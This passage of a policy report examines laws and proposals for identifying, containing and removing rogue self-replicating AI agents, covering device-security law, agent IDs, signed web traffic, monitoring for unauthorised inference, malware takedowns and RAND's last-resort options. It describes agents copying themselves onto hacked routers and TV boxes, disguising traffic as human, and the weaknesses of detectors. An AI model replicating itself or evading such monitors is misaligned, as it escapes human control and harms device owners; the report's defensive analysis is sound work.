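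New EU rules on defective products may eventually help some victims. They treat software as a product, make its manufacturer liable without proof of fault, and treat anyone who substantially modifies a product as the manufacturer of the new version. They cover only products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, which excludes the original model in the invented case. They also exempt free software supplied outside any business, which would probably protect a hobbyist who uploaded an altered version.

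### Security rules for the devices

Laws on household devices could slow the agent more than any AI law, because they apply no matter who released the agent or which model it runs. If the devices are hard to break into, the agent makes fewer copies of itself.

Britain's rules for consumer devices that connect to the internet, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, came into force on 29 April 2024. Each device must have its own password, or the buyer must set one. The manufacturer must also give people a way to report security flaws and state how long it will provide updates, though the rules set no minimum period. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

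A rule about passwords does not clearly cover the weakness in Zhou and Freeman's eight-device test, where the agent got in through an entry point that had no password. The EU's broader Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to sell products with secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and no known exploitable flaws. They must also supply security updates for at least five years, unless the product is likely to be used for less time.

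Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027, nine months after the invented outbreak. They apply to each item placed on the market from that date, even if the manufacturer designed it years earlier. Since 1 August 2025, a narrower set of EU rules has required new internet-connected devices that use radio, such as Wi-Fi, not to harm the network.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty already covers older devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that learn attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. In March 2027, these reports could give investigators their first reliable information about how the agent gets into a particular make of router. The duty will help less with an off-brand TV box whose manufacturer has closed down or doesn't read messages sent to it.

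The other requirements do not cover older devices. Britain's rules exclude a box that a customer bought before 29 April 2024, and the main EU duties exclude one placed on the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. California has required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020, but that law also applies only to new sales. Regulators can order a shop to stop selling an unsafe model and can sometimes order a recall, but many owners never hear about a recall or can't tell which brand they have. A family in Hamburg that bought its TV box in 2023 may lawfully keep it plugged in, and the manufacturer probably has no duty under these laws to repair the flaw if it never promised updates.

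## Proposals for identifying, containing and removing rogue agents

Laws that depend on finding a responsible party do little about an agent whose owner nobody can identify. Researchers and companies have therefore proposed measures that act on agents directly, or on the machines and services they need. Some would label agents before anything goes wrong. Others would deny a rogue agent computing power, delete its copies or, as a last resort, shut down the networks it uses.

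### Identifiers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed that agents carry an identifier, so that people and services can tell whether they are dealing with an agent and which one. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea in more detail. Each ID would belong to one running instance of an agent, as a tail number belongs to one aircraft rather than to every Boeing 747. It could include the agent's past incidents and links to any agents that created it or that it created. The company that runs the agent for its users would issue the ID and send it with each request to an outside service.

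A service can rely on an ID only if nobody altered it on the way, the claimed issuer issued it, and it belongs to the agent presenting it. The service can largely check these three things with existing cryptography, but it must also trust the issuer.

Chan and colleagues describe an agent that makes scam phone calls and creates other agents to help, using the services of several AI companies. If the phone service records each calling agent's ID, police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. They concede that police might be able to do this without IDs by tracing network addresses, so IDs might only save time. The scammer could also avoid IDs by using a company that doesn't issue them or by running the agents privately, unless the phone service refused agents without IDs.

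In a later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose "identity binding", which would link an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. They compare this to a car's number plate, and Remote ID does something similar for drones. They also propose letting auditors certify an agent's properties, but warn that certificates can mislead. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking, and a 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

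### Signed web traffic

Signed web traffic is closer to everyday use. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a method under development in a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. An agent's operator publishes a cryptographic key at a web address, and the agent signs its requests with a matching secret key. Websites use the published key to check the signature. Only someone with the secret key can produce a new valid signature, whereas anyone can put "oai" in a package name. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, already checks signatures of this kind.

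A valid signature links a request to a web address, but Meunier and Major write that it doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless. An operator with a bad reputation can move to a new address. An ordinary script can also use an agent's signed identity, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), so the signature doesn't prove that a language model is involved.

Meunier and Major also warn websites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, because most web requests, including those from people, have none. But a missing signature would be stronger evidence that an agent is rogue if nearly all honest agents signed and the website could already tell agents from people. Suppose a site is visited by 1,000 honest agents and ten rogue ones that never sign. Rogue agents make up about 1% of the unsigned agents if one honest agent in thirty signs, and about 17% if 95%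 of honest agents sign. In the second case, the site would have good reason to limit unsigned agents, though most of them would still be honest.

At the end of 2025, adoption was near the low end of that example. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 prominent agent products and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable names and network addresses, while six made their traffic look like a person's. The index counts products rather than traffic and relies on public information, so it is a rough guide to how many agents sign. *FP-Agent* (2026) describes voluntary signing as ineffective because some browsing agents don't identify themselves.

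Honest agents also have reasons not to sign. Cloudflare (2026) says that since 15 September 2026, websites that join its service have by default blocked traffic it classifies as agents on pages with advertisements. An agent that identifies itself is easy to classify, so this default may reward agents that disguise themselves. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest slowing down agents without IDs while still letting them use the service, to give developers a reason to adopt IDs.

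If OpenAI had signed its research agents' traffic, RubyGems could perhaps have learned in May 2026 whom to contact. OpenAI would have had to add the signatures on network equipment that the agents couldn't alter. Even then, requests that agents made through urlquery.net would have arrived without OpenAI's signature, because that site fetches pages itself.

Neither scheme stops a worm, because its author has no reason to label it and it breaks into machines instead of requesting access. Identifiers are more useful against an agent that needs a service from a legitimate business, such as a bank transfer or a rented server.

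### Identity checks for computing power

An agent that rents a server has to deal with a hosting company, which could check the customer's identity as a bank does. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such checks for customers who buy enough computing power to train a frontier model. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers.

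A self-replicating agent needs far less computing power than a company training a frontier model. Renting the single GPU that Palisade's smaller Qwen models needed would cost $720 to $1,440 for 30 days. Identity checks that covered only very large customers would miss such a small rental. Checking everyone would catch more, but a criminal could use a stolen identity, go through a reseller or choose a country without the rule. The checks would probably help investigators after an outbreak more than they would prevent one, since even a false account leaves records.

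Identity checks on hosting customers would do little about stolen computing power. When a worm takes over a rented server, the account belongs to the victim, who has already passed the check. An agent running on a hacked TV box doesn't need a hosting company, so the checks wouldn't apply to it.

### Detecting unexpected inference

Running an unauthorised model on someone else's hardware leaves signs. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual activity on graphics processors, new programs running inference, and network scanning. They add that defenders may miss these signs because agents vary how they transfer and set up copies, legitimate AI work looks much the same, and new copies can appear faster than people respond.

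The variety of methods is the least worrying of these, because it would defeat a detector that looks for a particular command but not one that measures how much data moves. Sending the largest Qwen model's 119 gigabytes within an hour requires an average of at least 260 megabits a second, whichever program sends it. A replica also has to use the processor, wherever it keeps its files.

Legitimate AI work is a bigger problem. If a company moved large models 1,000 times a day and its detector wrongly flagged 1% of these transfers, staff would get about 3,650 false alarms a year. They might well dismiss a single real replication along with them. The company could reduce the false alarms by comparing each new inference program with a list of approved jobs. This should work well in a tightly run data centre, but less well in a university laboratory where researchers start models whenever they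 like. The measurements should also come from equipment that an agent on the machine cannot alter.

The argument about speed depends on people disconnecting machines by hand, but software can do it soon after an alert. If each attempt takes an hour and a third of attempts succeed, roughly as with Qwen3.6-27B, a copy produces a successor about every three hours. Defenders would keep the reproduction number below 1 by isolating copies in less than three hours on average. Automatic isolation could do this, but a false alarm could also cause it to disconnect a hospital's server.

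On balance, the signals are good enough to justify monitoring places with many GPUs, which is also where a large model can run. Nobody has published a test of such monitoring against a self-replicating agent, and most homes have no monitoring.

### Separate networks and channels

Separating networks limits how far an undetected copy can spread. Guan and colleagues recommend wider use of "zero trust", in which a machine checks every connection, even from inside its own network. Network owners can do this without anyone else's cooperation. However, they have to maintain the access rules, and staff may need permission for tools they used to use freely.

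Chan and colleagues (2025) propose separate "agent channels" for online services. A booking site, for example, could give agents their own interface, then close it during an outbreak while people continued to book. To attract agents, the site could make this interface faster than the one for people. Agent channels would work best against harmful messages that spread between honest agents, because those agents would be using the channel. They would be less effective against a worm that posed as a person or broke into the server behind both interfaces.

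### Deleting malware from other people's machines

Police have already deleted malware from private computers without asking the owners. One example is PlugX, which the US Justice Department says hackers working for the Chinese government used for spying. One version spread through USB sticks. Its operators had apparently abandoned it, but infected computers kept contacting the same network address for instructions. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took control of that address for seven dollars and found 90,000 to 100,000 infected addresses contacting it each day. PlugX had a built-in command that made it delete itself.

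French authorities began using the command in July 2024. The FBI obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania that August, after testing the command to confirm that it did not affect legitimate files. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. It notified the owners through their internet providers.

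American courts can authorise such operations under a 2016 change to the rules of criminal procedure, which lets one judge approve remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. The rule allows investigators to "seize or copy" data, and the FBI treats deleting malware as a seizure. It used this power in April 2021 to remove back doors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers, but did not patch the flaw that had let the attackers in. In an operation against hijacked routers, announced in January 2024, the FBI also blocked reinfection, but restarting a router undid the block. A judge can reasonably limit changes to property whose owners have done nothing wrong, but a worm could return to machines that still have the same weakness.

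An American warrant doesn't give the FBI authority over computers in other countries. Sekoia offered its help to governments, and 34 countries asked for data on infections in their networks, but the deletions it supported went ahead in only ten of them and reached about 5,500 network addresses. Each government had to decide whether its law allowed anyone to alter a private computer. Sixteen months passed between Sekoia's takeover of the address and the end of the American operation, while an agent that doubled every three days could grow from one copy to a million in two months.

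International operations can move faster once the preparation is done. In August 2023 the FBI and European partners redirected traffic from Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, to FBI-controlled servers, which sent the computers a program to remove the malware. More than 200,000 of the computers were in the United States. But removal may not last while the people behind a botnet remain free. Police seized the servers of another botnet, Emotet, in January 2021 and removed the malware in April, but new infections appeared in November.

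In the PlugX and Qakbot cases, the infected machines took orders from servers that investigators could take over. A finished worm like the one the Toronto team designed would not need such a server. Police would have to persuade owners to clean their machines or find a way into each one. A court might approve breaking in, since the FBI used the attackers' own back doors in 2021. But the method might differ for every kind of device, and the FBI could not test it in advance on copies that rewrite their own code. The clean-up would also have to remove every copy, because when the Toronto researchers missed one, it spread again.

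Without accessing anyone's devices, internet providers could disconnect an infected household until it removed the agent. This would also cut off any phone or burglar alarm that used the same connection.

### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do if an AI had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. It covers only measures that might work globally and that the country might be able to take quickly and alone. It therefore leaves out local steps such as cutting power to a data centre, which would be far more proportionate against anything like the worms built so far.

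The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would therefore take about

(0.1 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The pulses could wreck power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. The pulses might also fail to stop the AI. A windowless metal building reduces a pulse about tenfold, and nobody can know how well real data centres would withstand a pulse without setting one off. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

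Shutting down the internet would disrupt payments, emergency services and the control of power and water systems. It would also be hard, because the internet has no central switch. The United States might have most success with the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level are based there. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most names would continue to work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically cutting the connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it, without the internet to coordinate their work or send a deletion command like the one used against PlugX.

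The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would spread to the same machines and use up the computing power it needs, while others would hunt down and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks this is relatively more likely to work but highly speculative. A hunting program would need enough autonomy to defeat its target, and its makers might lose control of it too. It would have an advantage in computing power, because governments could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used.

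The Welchia worm, released in August 2003, is a discouraging precedent. It removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch, but it generated so much traffic that it overloaded many of the networks it was supposed to help.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on preventing such a crisis and agreeing in advance how to respond. A government would also need to know who was behind an attack before choosing a response. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue agents, and attribution emerged as a key need for the international response. If officials mistook a worm that nobody controlled for a rival's weapon, they might retaliate against a country that was also a victim.

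### Hardware locks, registration and control of parts

Some of these measures also work for drones and other physical machines, though lawful owners would bear much of the cost.

| Measure | Use on drones | Possible use for AI | Cost to lawful users | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Runs only approved firmware | Runs only approved models, or reports a chip's location | Harder repairs and less freedom to modify | Machines built from unlocked parts |
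| Registration | Links a drone to an owner | Links large groups of chips to an operator | A fee, paperwork and some loss of privacy | People who don't register |
| Control of parts | Licences for certain components | Licences for advanced chips | Delays and higher prices | Common parts, smuggling and stolen equipment |

A tamper-resistant drone would have a chip that prevented it from starting unless its firmware had the manufacturer's digital signature. Most owners would then be unable to remove a flight limit, but they would also be unable to install free software such as ArduPilot or fix a fault after the manufacturer stopped supporting the model. The lock would protect whatever limit the manufacturer chose, so it would not have stopped DJI from replacing its no-fly zones with warnings. Manufacturers would also have to keep repairing flaws in the lock.

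The same kind of chip could be more acceptable in a data centre, where a server's owner could keep worms off it by setting the chip to run only models the owner had approved. The owner would hold the key, so the lock would stop thieves without restricting lawful use. With a drone, the owner is often the person the lock is meant to stop, so someone else must hold the key. Governments also want some control over who uses AI chips. A bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, objects to going further and adding a remote off switch, because hackers might learn to use it. The objection is serious, since one flaw could disable hospitals and power companies along with the intended target.

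Drone registration costs American owners $5 for three years and helps police trace careless pilots, but someone planning an attack can avoid registering. A register of large data centres would be manageable because there are few of them and they are hard to hide. Registering every gaming computer or TV box that could help run a small model would burden millions of people, and the register would soon be out of date.

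Controls on parts work poorly for small drones because the same motors, cameras and batteries go into toys and farm equipment. Sanctions did not keep American components out of Iran's drones. Advanced AI chips are easier to control because few companies can make them. But a worm runs on chips that other people have lawfully bought, and small models need less specialised hardware.

For military weapons, a tamper-resistant recorder may be more useful than a lock, because an army can order its supplier to leave the lock out. A recorder could preserve evidence of who switched off the requirement for human approval, if the army agreed to install it and let investigators see the records.

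### Objections from privacy and open source

Identity systems could expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues worry in particular about whistleblowers and people at risk of harassment. Even an ID without a name can reveal its user if websites compare when and where the same agent appeared. A company that kept a list of which user ran which agent would also be an attractive target for hackers, and a government could force it to hand over the list.

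They reply that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and disclose it only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Meunier and Major similarly advise that a signing key represent a company or a role, such as a news aggregator, rather than an individual. These safeguards reduce the risk but don't remove it, because the intermediary still holds the names. It therefore makes sense to require identification only where an agent could do serious harm, such as in large financial transfers, and to let people use agents anonymously for ordinary browsing. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs for now.

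The open-source objection is that websites might accept only IDs issued by large companies. Someone running an open-weight model at home would then have to get an ID from one of those companies or lose access to much of the web. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives website owners free security certificates. This would solve the access problem, but criminals could get IDs just as easily. Checking each applicant's identity would make an ID better evidence of who was responsible for an agent, but it would again shut out people who lack accepted documents or have reason to hide their names.

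Hardware locks meet similar resistance from people who repair machines or write free software for them. Manufacturers could offer an official way to unlock a device and record who asked, as DJI once did for restricted zones. A university could then install its own flight software, and investigators would know that it had. But the manufacturer would still decide who could modify a device after selling it, which many open-source developers object to.
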